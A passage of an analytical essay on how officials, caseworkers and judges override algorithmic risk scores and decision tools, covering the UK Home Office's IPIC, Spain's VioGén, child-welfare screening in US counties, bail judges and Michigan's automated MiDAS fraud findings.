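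Privacy International, a London campaign group, obtained redacted manuals and training guides for the tool after a year of freedom-of-information requests. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials have to give an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International argued that these features push staff towards accepting recommendations, and asked what would stop an official with targets and a backlog from rubber-stamping them.

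The second row of the table above is the requirement to explain a rejection. The longer the explanation takes, the more this pushes officials towards accepting, though ticking one reason in a list would hardly matter. There is also a decent case for asking, because a rejection means that an official knows something the business rules missed, and her reason could help to correct the rule. A reason for accepting would often amount to "I agree", but the department could get some of the same benefit by asking for reasons on a random sample of acceptances.

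The time limits are harder to interpret because they have two effects. A longer period for changing a rejection makes rejecting less risky for the official, which in the model lowers R and encourages overrides. But it also gives the department more time to reverse a rejection than an acceptance. Suppose an official can change a rejection for ten days and an acceptance for two (both periods are made up), and new information about a case is equally likely to arrive on any of the ten days. She could then use all of the information that counts against a rejection, but only a fifth of what counts against an acceptance. Over time, more rejections would become acceptances than the reverse.

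The Home Office told the ICO that staff decide, that there are "no targets on levels of accept and rejects", and that it encourages staff to reject a recommendation they consider inappropriate. Accepting a recommendation does not start the action, because a member of staff must still enter it in the main casework system. This complicates the argument that officials accept recommendations because doing so takes less effort. If the entry takes ten minutes and explaining a rejection takes two, accepting is slower. It may not feel slower to the official, however, because entering an action moves the case forward and explaining a rejection does not.

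Privacy International's worry about workload remains even without targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations. A target for the number of cases handled would still discourage caseworkers from taking the time to explain a rejection. Rejection rates by team and workload would be better evidence of this than the manuals. The department checks the tool once a year, using a random sample of data from a feature or business rule. That may catch a faulty rule, but it doesn't check whether caseworkers accepted recommendations they should have rejected.

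The two sides also disagree about what can happen when an official wrongly accepts a recommendation. According to Privacy International, the training material mentions recommendations about bail conditions, deportations and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens who lived in Britain before Brexit stay there. The Home Office says that IPIC recommends only which case a caseworker should prioritise, not whether to grant or refuse an application or bail. The distinction matters less to the person concerned if being prioritised leads to a visit from enforcement officers. If several people have equally weak claims to remain, the order in which the Home Office takes up their cases determines who has to leave first.

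In November 2024 the ICO ruled that the Home Office could withhold the parts of the documents it had blacked out. The department had argued that migrants could use the details to make their cases look like low priorities. The requester replied that people can know what a tool recommends without knowing how it gets there, and that migrants would also need to know the weights and control the facts. The Commissioner found it likely enough that disclosure would help people evade immigration controls. He also accepted the Home Office's account that IPIC involves no automated decisions and no profiling, although the requester had asked why the Home Office itself considered the tool to be profiling with a significant effect on people. The ruling did not decide whether the tool complies with data-protection law.

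Privacy International raised that second question in a complaint to the ICO on 18 August 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*, the group argued that "design nudges" lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, and asked the regulator to stop the Home Office from processing personal data with two tools. The second is the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which the department uses in quarterly reviews of people who wear a GPS ankle tag as a condition of immigration bail. It calculates a "harm score" that sets the minimum time a person stays tagged, and recommends whether the person should keep the tag or switch to a portable device that they must unlock with biometric checks several times a day. Staff used it for more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023. Privacy International estimates that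 the two tools have probably produced recommendations on tens of thousands of people.

An earlier complaint by the same group led the ICO to issue a formal warning to the Home Office over its tagging of asylum seekers. The newer complaint has moved slowly. Computer Weekly's headline announces an investigation, but the article quotes no statement from the regulator, and the case file in Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* lists the complaint and its annexes but no decision. An ICO spokesperson has said only that the office is "actively engaging" with the Home Office on immigration matters, according to Biometric Update's *ICO reprimands UK Home Office over border watchlist errors*.

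In February 2026 the ICO also began to sort complaints by the harm they allege. Two campaign groups, the Good Law Project and the Open Rights Group, threatened to sue, saying that the ICO would keep complaints about low or moderate harm on file without investigating them. The regulator replied that its initial screening legally counts as an investigation, as Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* reported. A complaint about vulnerable people and possible deportation ought to rank high under the new criteria, so the sorting alone doesn't explain the delay.

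The regulator reprimanded the Home Office over a different system, the Helios border watchlist, which went live on 2 October 2024. Staff could not correct a wrong record themselves and had to report it to whoever owned the original data, but the department had set up no dedicated way to do so. In the first ten days staff sent 87 correction requests to a team that could no longer make the corrections, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*. The department introduced a temporary reporting form on 25 October 2025. By March 2026 staff had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the department had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. Some of that was a year's backlog, but the figures fit the cost model, because staff had been seeing mistakes all along and reported them in large numbers once they had a form.

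In October 2026, an Open Rights Group report named IPIC among the tools the Home Office had introduced with almost no public disclosure. The department replied, much as it had in 2024, that artificial intelligence does not replace human decisions, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, which summarises a Guardian report.

### VioGén: officers may raise the level

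Spain's Interior Ministry has used VioGén since 2007 to assess women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a form about the assault, the man's behaviour and the woman's circumstances, and the software returns a risk level. Each level comes with police measures. Until 2025, the ministry's protocol set these out for five levels.

| Level | Examples of police measures |
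|---|---|
| Negligible ("not appreciated") | Information about rights and support services |
| Low | A number to ring at any hour, occasional calls from the police, advice on self-protection |
| Medium | Occasional patrols at home and work, an escort to court hearings |
| High | Frequent patrols, checks on the man's movements |
| Extreme | Constant protection until the immediate threat has passed |

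The level also determines how soon the police must assess the woman again, from 72 hours at the extreme level to 60 days at the low one. A judge decides separately whether to issue a protection order, but can read the police assessment.

Under the protocol, an officer may keep or raise the automatic level but may not lower it. A woman's level can come down at a later assessment, when an officer completes a new form. The rule makes sense if failing to protect a woman in danger is much worse than sending a patrol to one who turns out not to need it. But a police station has a limited number of patrols, so each case an officer raises leaves fewer for other women.

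Officials told the New York Times that officers accept the software's risk level about 95% of the time (Satariano and Toll Pifarré, 2024, *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her*). This figure is inflated because officers can raise the level but not lower it. If officers assess 1,000 women and think the level is too low for 50 and too high for 70, they can raise the 50 but cannot lower the 70. The records then show 95% acceptance, although officers disagreed with 12% of the results. The records also don't show when an officer expects a level she doesn't like and changes her answer to a doubtful question on the form to avoid it.

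In the cost model, the main drawback of raising a risk level is the extra patrols that the officer's colleagues must carry out. If she leaves a low level unchanged and the man attacks again, she can blame the software. Both give her a reason not to override the score, even though the protocol allows officers only to raise levels.

In January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband beat her in their home near Madrid. An officer asked her the form's 35 questions, and VioGén rated her risk as low. The police could have raised the level, but they accepted the rating. Seven weeks later, her husband stabbed her to death and killed himself.

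Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed, according to government figures in the same article. Satariano and Toll Pifarré also examined a judicial review of 98 of these homicides and found that the software had rated 55 of the women (56%) at negligible or low risk. That share may not hold for all 247, because the 98 may not be typical of the rest. The figures also don't show how many of the 55 an officer could have saved by raising the level, since that depends on what the police knew at the time and whether more patrols would have stopped the killer.

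The levels have some value despite the 55. In 2024 about 83% of the women with active cases were rated at negligible or low risk. If the ratings had no relation to risk, about 83% of the women killed should have come from those two levels, but in the judicial review 56% did. By these numbers, a woman rated medium or higher was nearly four times as likely to be killed as one rated lower. The comparison is rough because it uses killings from many years but the caseload of a single year. It may also understate how well the ratings work, since women at the higher levels had police protection that probably prevented some deaths. Still, when killings are rare, a large group at low risk can produce more deaths than a small group at high risk, and officers have the most room to intervene at the low levels.

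The numbers are larger for further violence short of homicide. By the ministry's own count, about 8% of the women rated as negligible risk and 14% of those rated as low risk later reported being harmed again.

The ministry defended the system to the New York Times, saying that homicide is too rare to predict accurately and that the women killed after an assessment make up about 0.03% of the 814,000 victims reported since 2007. It also said that repeat attacks had fallen over the same period from 40% of cases to about 15%. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who helped to create VioGén, said that Spain would have more killings and more violence without it. The tool may well have contributed to the fall in repeat attacks, but the police, the courts and support services for victims also changed over those years, so a comparison of before and after can't isolate its effect. Even if VioGén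 caused the whole fall, we still wouldn't know how much was due to officers' overrides rather than to the forms, risk levels, patrols and repeat assessments.

In January 2025 the ministry replaced the system with VioGén 2 and issued a new protocol. It abolished the negligible level, so every woman the system assesses now starts at low risk or above. This helps women whom the old software would have rated negligible, without an officer having to override the score. It would have changed less for Lobna Hemid, who was already rated low. Patrols began at the medium level, and moving a woman from low to medium still required a higher score or an officer willing to override.

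### Published rates from Poland and Catalonia

Staff at Polish job centres changed their tool's output far less often. From 2014, a computer scored each unemployed person's answers to 24 questions and assigned one of three profiles, which limited the kinds of help the job centre could offer. People in the first profile mostly needed job offers, and those in the second could get training or subsidised work. About a third of the unemployed were in the third profile, for people rated furthest from employment, and had access to only a few programmes.

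The clerk who conducted the interview could change the profile. Clerks did so in 0.58% of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), which Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz wrote for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. The researchers attributed the low rate to lack of time, fear of trouble with superiors and a belief that the computer was objective. In the cost model, these are a high E, a high R and a low q, respectively. Some clerks who believed the computer was objective may never have considered whether changing a profile was worth the effort.

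An unemployed person had no formal appeal against the profile, so the clerk's override was the main protection against a mistake. A clerk could also change the profile without an override, by rewording a question or recording a different answer, and the 0.58% override rate would not include such changes. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament had to specify by statute which data the job centres could use for profiling. The government abolished the scheme the following year.

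Catalonia's prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate several risks, including that a prisoner will commit another violent offence or fail to return from leave. Staff fill in up to 43 items, many of which call for professional judgement, and an algorithm rates each risk as low, medium or high. The ratings inform decisions on leave and parole. Saura and Aragó reported in the newspaper La Vanguardia in 2021 that staff changed the algorithm's rating in 3.2% of cases.

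Staff changed about 5% of results in VioGén, 3.2% in RisCanvi and 0.58% of the Polish profiles. These shares don't show which staff were most independent. Spanish officers could move a result in one direction only, so their 5% leaves out disagreements in the other direction. Catalan prison staff put much of their own judgement into the 43 items before the algorithm runs, so they have less reason to correct the result afterwards. The Polish interview gave clerks less room for judgement, which should have led to more corrections. Their low share makes it more believable that, as Panoptykon explains, clerks were allowed to disagree but had little time to do so and expected trouble if they did.

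## What overrides do to the quality of decisions

The Polish, Catalan and Spanish figures measure how often staff override a tool's output, not whether they are right to. A clerk who changes one profile in 200 may be correcting the tool's worst mistakes or introducing new ones.

### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose a tool gives a yes-or-no answer in each of 10,000 cases and gets 1,500 of them wrong. Reviewers override 500 answers, correcting 300 that were wrong and changing 200 that were right. The number of errors falls from 1,500 to 1,500 − 300 + 200 = 1,400.

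Overriding reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides correct a mistake, because each of the others spoils a correct answer. This is hard to achieve. The tool is wrong in 15% of cases, so reviewers who overrode 500 cases at random would correct about 75 mistakes. Reviewers who corrected 200 would be far better than chance at spotting mistakes, but they would also spoil 300 correct answers and raise the total number of errors from 1,500 to 1,600.

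The count also gives every error the same weight. Suppose the 300 corrections spare people a needless investigation, while the 200 new errors leave real abuse unexamined. If a miss is twice as harmful as a false alarm, these overrides do more harm than good even though they reduce the number of errors.

Reviewers who agree with a tool 95% of the time, the rate that Spanish officials gave for VioGén, override 500 of every 10,000 answers. They can correct at most 500 errors, so if the tool makes 1,500, at least 1,000 remain. To correct all 1,500, they would have to agree with the tool no more than 85% of the time.

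But a 95% agreement rate with the tool does not prove that reviewers are rubber-stamping its decisions. All four groups in this table agree with the tool 95% of the time.

| Reviewers | Tool's errors | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in 60% of their overrides | 1,500 | 300 | 200 | 1,400 |
| Right in every override | 1,500 | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Override at random | 1,500 | 75 | 425 | 1,850 |
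| Right in every override, with a better tool | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

A reviewer's agreement with the tool also doesn't show that the tool influenced the decision, since the reviewer might have reached the same answer without it. To measure influence, researchers need to compare decisions made with and without the score, or find similar cases in which reviewers saw different scores.

### When Allegheny's scores were wrong

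A fault in Allegheny County's screening tool made such a comparison possible. Some time after introducing the tool, the county discovered that some database queries were returning zeros for family information the model needed. Call workers had therefore sometimes seen an incorrect score, though the error was usually small. The county disclosed the fault and let researchers compare the displayed scores with the corrected ones.

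De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, analysed 11,802 referrals. Among those displayed with a score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the ones whose corrected score was higher and about 30% of the rest. If workers had relied only on the screen, referrals with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation. Of the referrals investigated, the county accepted more than half of the first group for services, compared with 15% of the second. The workers seem to have noticed real problems that the displayed score missed.

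It is less clear that the workers were unaffected by scores that were too high. At the time, the software flagged a referral, making investigation the default, whenever any child's score for removal from home reached 18. Workers investigated 66% of all flagged referrals and 57% of those that the software had flagged by mistake.

The same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, published a follow-up in 2022 under the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They compared 12,680 referrals from before the tool was introduced with 10,946 from the months after. Only 41 of the later referrals had a mistaken flag, so the nine-point difference in the first paper could easily be chance. They also compared these 41 referrals with similar ones that had no flag. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high with the flag, though this increase missed the strict significance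 threshold they had set (p = 0.02, against a limit of 0.01). Investigations of the mistakenly flagged referrals also seemed less likely to lead to services. Together, the two comparisons suggest that workers partly resisted a mistaken flag but still gave it some weight.

The workers did generally take the tool into account. After the county adopted it, they investigated 77% of the referrals whose corrected score called for a flag, up from 65%, and 49% of the others, down from 61%. The share of investigated referrals that the county accepted for services rose from 14% to 17%.

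The glitch did not affect families at random, which limits what we can learn from it. A zero is wrong only if the family has a record, so the displayed score was probably too low mainly for families with a long history, and workers could read that history in the county's records. They might have done worse with a subtler fault that they could not detect from the file, such as a badly weighted factor. Many had also screened calls for years without a score, and both papers raise the question of whether staff who joined after the tool arrived would correct its errors as well as they did.

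### Racial gaps and a disputed measure of accuracy

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the county's decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of relying on the software's score alone, investigating every child who scored 15 or more and dismissing the rest.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
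|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |

The racial gap in the decisions of workers using the tool was less than half what the tool alone would have produced. The gap fell from 11.3 to 9 points after the tool was introduced, but the whole county started using it at once, so other changes around that time could explain the fall. Fogliato and colleagues, who counted referrals instead of children and used a somewhat different sample, found a gap of nine points both before and after.

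Cheng and colleagues also observed and interviewed 13 caseworkers and supervisors. Most thought the tool scored families too high if they had a long record with public services, and too low if they had used private doctors and therapists. Correcting for this narrowed the racial gap because Black families in the county had more public-service records, but several workers said they had not been trying to narrow it. One family scored 20, the maximum, but the child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no point in an investigation. Another family scored only 11, but the caseworker recommended investigating because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, earlier truancy and serious dental problems.

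By the researchers' measure, however, the overrides reduced accuracy. The tool alone would have made the correct decision for 51.0% of children, while workers using the tool did so for 46.5%, a difference of 450 errors per 10,000 cases. The measure counts an investigation as correct if the county removed the child from home within two years or somebody reported the child again within two months, and a dismissal as correct if neither happened.

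Workers objected to both outcomes. A second report may come from a divorced parent retaliating against the other, and a child may enter foster care because of a quarrel at home that involved no abuse. Workers said they were looking for more immediate danger, such as an empty fridge or a parent under the influence of drugs. The measure also has a flaw that particularly affects overrides. If a worker dismisses a referral that would have been investigated on the tool's score alone, nobody can know what an investigation would have led to, so the researchers had to judge the tool's output by what happened after the opposite decision.

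For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Anna Kawakami and colleagues interviewed child-welfare workers and found that organisational pressure also affected how much they relied on the score. A worker's agreement with the score may therefore reflect what she thinks her managers want as well as her view of the family.

### Scores that barely changed decisions

In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers decide which child welfare reports to investigate. The county randomly gave some teams access to a risk score from 1 to 20 and told them to open it only after reaching an initial decision. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studies transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports, some with a score and some without.

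They found two cases in which a high score changed the decision. One team had dismissed an ambiguous report of physical abuse and reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. Another had dismissed a report of sexual abuse because colleagues were already reviewing an earlier report about the child, but after seeing a score of 20 it alerted those colleagues to the new allegation. Across the sample, the researchers found no association between scores and decisions (p = 0.72). But the sample is small, and by a rough calculation from their figures, a score ten points higher could have nearly doubled the odds of an investigation.

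In the transcripts, teams that disagreed with a score usually kept their decision and looked for a fault in the model, such as too much weight on old history or on alcohol. Some objections were sound. The model did not use the current report, so it could not account for a new injury. But caseworkers also expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, although the model did not use them. When a score matched their decision, nobody in the transcripts questioned it. Teams that look for faults only in unwelcome scores will miss errors that support their decisions. The teams also got little from mid-range scores, which one caseworker called "useless".

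A large county in the western United States introduced a similar tool in December 2021, but its computer system could display the score only in morning meetings. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares those meetings with the afternoon ones. In the paper's fullest model, using the tool was associated with a drop of about nine percentage points in the share of low-risk reports investigated. The paper found no such effect for high-risk reports, and the effects faded over time.

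This evidence is weaker than the abstract suggests. Haim and Vaithianathan describe using about 130,000 observations to compare how morning and afternoon decisions changed when the tool arrived. Their main regressions use only 6,845, and they acknowledge among the limitations that unreliable timestamps made that comparison impossible. After the tool arrived, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, but without reliable earlier data, nobody can tell how much of that difference existed before the tool. Vaithianathan also belongs to the research centre that helped develop Douglas County's tool, so a replication by outsiders would be useful.

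*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test of how scores influence admissions officers at a selective American university. The researchers trained two models on slightly different sets of past applications to score each applicant's likelihood of admission from 1 to 10. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see.

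If officers relied on the score, applicants who happened to get the higher of their two scores should have been admitted more often. Their admission rate was 0.42 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). But only 5.4% of all applicants were admitted, so even a small effect would matter. The data are compatible with an effect of about one percentage point, which would raise the chances of an applicant with the lower score by roughly a quarter.

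The university used the scores to help officers decide where to focus, and no score admitted or rejected anyone automatically. The result might therefore not hold in an office where a high score triggers a default action. It also can't show whether the officers chose well, because there is no correct list of students to admit.

### Judges who override

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2025) measured the quality of bail judges' decisions to override an algorithm's recommendations. Researchers can see whether a released defendant commits an offence or misses court, but not what a detained defendant would have done if released. Because courts assigned cases to judges almost at random, strict and lenient judges dealt with similar defendants. The researchers therefore used the outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges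 to help estimate what those detained by stricter judges would have done.

In one study, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking events in a defendant's past.

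Judges may also override a score because they have a different aim. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia's use of risk scores in sentencing for serious crimes. According to a summary of their findings by Lee and colleagues, high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. Youth makes a new offence more likely, but many people also consider it a reason for mercy, so a judge who is lenient with a 19-year-old may fully accept the tool's prediction. Judges used the scores less over time, and the tool did not bring the improvement in public safety that its designers had expected.

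Overrides can widen a racial gap as well as narrow it. According to Lee and colleagues, Albright found that Kentucky judges more often replaced a lenient recommendation with harsher bail conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

Judges in Maryland faced a problem similar to Allegheny's glitch, because officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. A 2012 study by Shawn Bushway and colleagues looked at how judges responded. As Fogliato and colleagues describe it, judges became more lenient when the recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly low, but tended to discount recommendations that were too high. The Maryland judges thus caught mainly the recommendations that were too high, whereas the Allegheny workers seem to have been better at noticing scores that were too low.

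### Why the findings differ

Some of the disagreement comes from different comparisons. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compared judges who overrode an algorithm with the algorithm alone. Other researchers compare staff who have a tool with staff who don't. In a randomised trial in child welfare that Haim and Vaithianathan summarise, Grimon and Mills found that access to a risk tool made decisions more accurate and reduced the injuries that hospitals recorded. In the same office, a tool could improve its users' decisions even if their overrides made the final result worse than the tool's own answers.

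Private information, meaning relevant facts the reviewer has and the tool lacks, explains more of the difference. The tools in Allegheny and Douglas County did not use the current report, so the workers always had important information that the tools lacked. A pretrial tool usually already accounts for the charge and the criminal record. The judge can still learn something useful at the hearing, such as that the defendant has a new job, but much of what she sees there may be irrelevant.

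Reviewers need feedback to learn which of their overrides are mistakes. Suppose a judge detains 100 people whom the tool would have released, and 90 of them would have stayed out of trouble. She will never hear about those 90 mistakes. If she releases someone against the tool's advice and he commits a robbery, she may read about it in the newspaper. Over a career, she could become steadily harsher without becoming more accurate.

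Experience helps if it has taught people to use the underlying records, as it apparently had in Allegheny. Years on the job alone are not enough, since the bail judges were not novices. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, staff did screening only a few times a month, so they had less practice with both the task and the tool.

The available outcomes also determine which errors researchers can find. If they use removal from home as the outcome, they can miss abuse that the agency never noticed, and they can count a needless removal as proof that the family was dangerous. Hospital injuries are a better check because doctors record them independently of the agency's decision, but they leave out most neglect. None of these measures includes the harm that a needless investigation does to a family. If reviewers mostly use their overrides to prevent such investigations, much of the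 benefit will be missing from the data.

### Restricting discretion or keeping it

An agency that distrusts overrides could require staff to follow the tool except in rare cases. The results on bail judges support this, and so does the principle that a person's treatment should not depend on which official handles the case. Haim and Vaithianathan propose a milder rule, under which teams would investigate every report rated high or very high unless they gave reasons not to. They also found that scores predicted removals from home better than the teams' decisions did.

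But a screening team is trying to do more than predict removals, and a family can need help even when the children can safely stay at home. A strict rule would also bind staff when the tool breaks down. If Allegheny's workers had been required to follow the displayed scores, they would have dismissed some of the families whose records the glitch had turned into zeros.

De-Arteaga and colleagues use that episode to argue that staff should stay free to contradict the tool, and Cheng and colleagues add evidence of the racial gap that full automation would have produced. The counterargument is that discretion protects people only if staff use it well, and in Kentucky it left Black defendants worse off. Even in Allegheny, where workers corrected individual scores, the fault persisted for about a year and a half. They saw only the score, not the facts behind it, so they had little chance to notice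 the zeros. Displaying those facts might have exposed the fault sooner, though De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that workers might then have trusted the display and stopped checking the original records.

If some reviewers override well and most do not, an agency might let only the good ones override, but they are hard to identify. Suppose 30 of a judge's 50 overrides were right. Her long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 46% and 74%, so the agency can't be confident that her overrides do more good than harm. After 400 overrides with the same share right, the range would narrow to between 55% and 65%. Many reviewers will never override that often, and when a judge detains someone, nobody can directly observe whether she was right.

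An agency can also vary discretion by type of case. It has most reason to allow overrides where staff regularly learn information that is unavailable to the model, such as what a caller has just said about a child, and less reason where staff only reread the same data. To vary discretion this way, the agency would have to examine overrides by type of case and reason, and the overall agreement rate would be little help.

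### Procedures that researchers have tested

An agency can protect a reviewer's judgement by having her record it before she sees the score, as the Douglas County teams roughly did. This also gives the agency better data. Suppose a reviewer first disagrees with the tool in 200 of 1,000 cases, then changes her mind in 150 of them after seeing the score. She ends up agreeing with the tool in 95% of cases, though her independent judgement matched it in only 80%. If the tool was right in 120 of those 150 cases, deferring to it corrected 120 of her mistakes and introduced 30 new ones.

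Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the tool's output can make them less likely to accept good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato, Shreya Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI system. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the system's answer agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. Once people have committed to an answer, they may defend it just as readily when it is wrong. Fogliato and colleagues report that other experiments with this approach have had mixed results. The procedure seems most suitable where reviewers have strong information that the tool lacks and the main worry is that they defer to the tool too much.

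An agency can also plant cases that it knows the tool gets wrong. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested a form of this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process with an automated adviser. Participants who had experienced the adviser's failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, but they were still at risk of following wrong advice. The experiment was small, and the participants were not making decisions about people.

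Lee and colleagues rejected deliberately showing worse scores for real applicants, because that would mean knowingly putting them at a disadvantage. Planted cases should therefore be invented or long closed. They should also include some where the tool's output is correct, because otherwise a reviewer could get full marks by rejecting everything.

Overrides that reduce errors in a test can add errors in real use if the tool is wrong less often there. Suppose a test contains 50 wrong answers and 150 right ones, and a reviewer rejects 30 of the wrong ones and 10 of the right ones. She has removed 20 errors on balance. But if the tool is wrong in only 5% of real cases and she rejects right and wrong answers at the same rates, then in 1,000 cases she will correct 30 errors and introduce about 63 new ones. At those rates, her overrides help only if the tool is wrong more than 10% of the time.

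Override budgets limit how many outputs a reviewer may change. The reviewer in the previous section's cost model had 80 outputs that she thought 90% likely to be wrong and 120 that she thought 60% likely to be wrong. If her estimates are accurate, overriding all 200 removes a net 88 errors. With a budget of 80, she would choose the clearest cases and remove a net 64. A reviewer who is right in only 30% of her overrides would add a net 80 errors with 200 overrides, but only 32 with the budget. The budget therefore reduces the good reviewer's benefit by about a quarter and the bad reviewer's damage by more than half.

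In experiments published in 2018, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to predict students' test scores and let them choose whether to rely on a statistical model. About a third chose the model when they had to accept all of its forecasts, compared with about three-quarters when they could change 10 of its 20 forecasts. A limited right to override can therefore make people more willing to use a tool.

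An override budget is harder to justify for decisions about benefits or liberty. Cases arrive one at a time, so a reviewer cannot compare them all and pick the clearest mistakes. If she has used up her monthly overrides by the 25th, a claimant whose case comes up on the 26th with an obvious error would have to wait or accept the wrong result. An agency could let her exceed the budget with a colleague's agreement, and the budget would then become a rule that her later overrides need a second signature.

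## Cases in which officials, doctors and analysts could not change the result

An override budget works only if reviewers can change results. In several well-documented failures, the people closest to a wrong result could not change it, or could do so in theory but not in practice. A reviewer can correct a result only if she sees the case at some step in the process, has the authority to change the outcome, has information about the case and the tool's output, has enough time, and will not be penalised for disagreeing. Most of the organisations in these cases left two or more of these conditions unmet.

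### Michigan: fraud findings with no human step

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect and punish benefit fraud. According to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024), the state was short of money after the 2008 financial crisis, and its auditor had found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. MiDAS checked for discrepancies between the wages employers reported and the benefits people claimed. It then used "logic trees", fixed sequences of if-then rules that the agency controlled, to decide whether there was fraud, so staff had no risk score to weigh.

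In December 2020, a federal judge in the Eastern District of Michigan described the software's steps in *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*. When the software found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper. If no reply arrived in time, it recorded that the claimant had deliberately deceived the agency. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant indicated that she had not meant to give false information. The software then demanded the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days and did not pay, it ordered the seizure of her tax refunds, and after that the agency took money from her wages.

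Fraud requires intent, and MiDAS had no way to assess intent. Kristen Mendyk, one of the people who sued, said she had reported the wrong wages by mistake. The agency sent its questionnaire and notices to an address she had left. Its records marked the decisions on her case "batch", meaning they were automatic. The software had moved the case from one stage to the next within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. It charged her $9,355 in overpayments and $22,702 in penalties. By her account, the agency collected almost $6,000 before she learned of the findings. Mendyk later admitted the fraud in a settlement with the agency, so she is not a clear example of an innocent claimant, but nobody had considered her intent before the penalty took effect.

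MiDAS accused many people of fraud with no human involvement, but staff took part in some cases. The legal scholar Gilman's statement that it accused over 40,000 people "without any human involvement" is therefore too broad. An examiner opened the fraud case against Patti Jo Cahoo, another plaintiff, and an agency witness believed that an examiner had also made the decision. This made little difference to her, because staff who decided cases used the same logic trees as the software, and these required a finding of fraud if the claimant had not answered the questionnaire. Cahoo had not answered it, so the agency demanded $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380.

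The agency's consultant, CSG Government Solutions, had suggested that the software only recommend decisions, which an examiner would then review. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval only to disagree with the software. CSG also wanted the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered the penalties too harsh. The proposal would have added the missing human review but discouraged examiners from overruling the software.

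Several officials who dealt with the consequences had no power over the findings, according to testimony in the District Court's 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. Debra Singleton, who led the unit that collected overpayments, said she could not stop a collection. If callers disputed the finding itself, her staff told them to hang up and ring customer service. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the policy unit, said he had recommended against the fraud logic trees and that his advice "went unheeded", though the court could not tell which director had received it.

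Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became director in April 2014, did have the power to change the system. In August 2015, nearly two years after the launch, she had the automated fraud decisions switched off because staff had told her that the software was finding fraud too often. A month later the US Department of Labor warned her that an automated system was not allowed to make fraud determinations. She replied that the federal rules contained no such limit.

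The backlog of claimants' appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to a state audit reported by FOX 17 (2016). Carr writes that when lawyers challenged the findings, the agency could offer no evidence for them.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency eventually reviewed 62,784 fraud cases in which nobody had appealed, according to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The computer alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85% of those findings. An investigator had also handled the other 22,589, and the agency reversed 44% of those. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave a similar interim figure of 47.5%. The often-quoted 93% error rate, which Carr repeats, comes from a newspaper report published before the review was complete.

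In its defence, the agency said that most of the people it cleared had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. In other cases it had misread employers' quarterly wage figures, and later learned that some claimants had not earned those wages in the weeks for which they claimed benefits.

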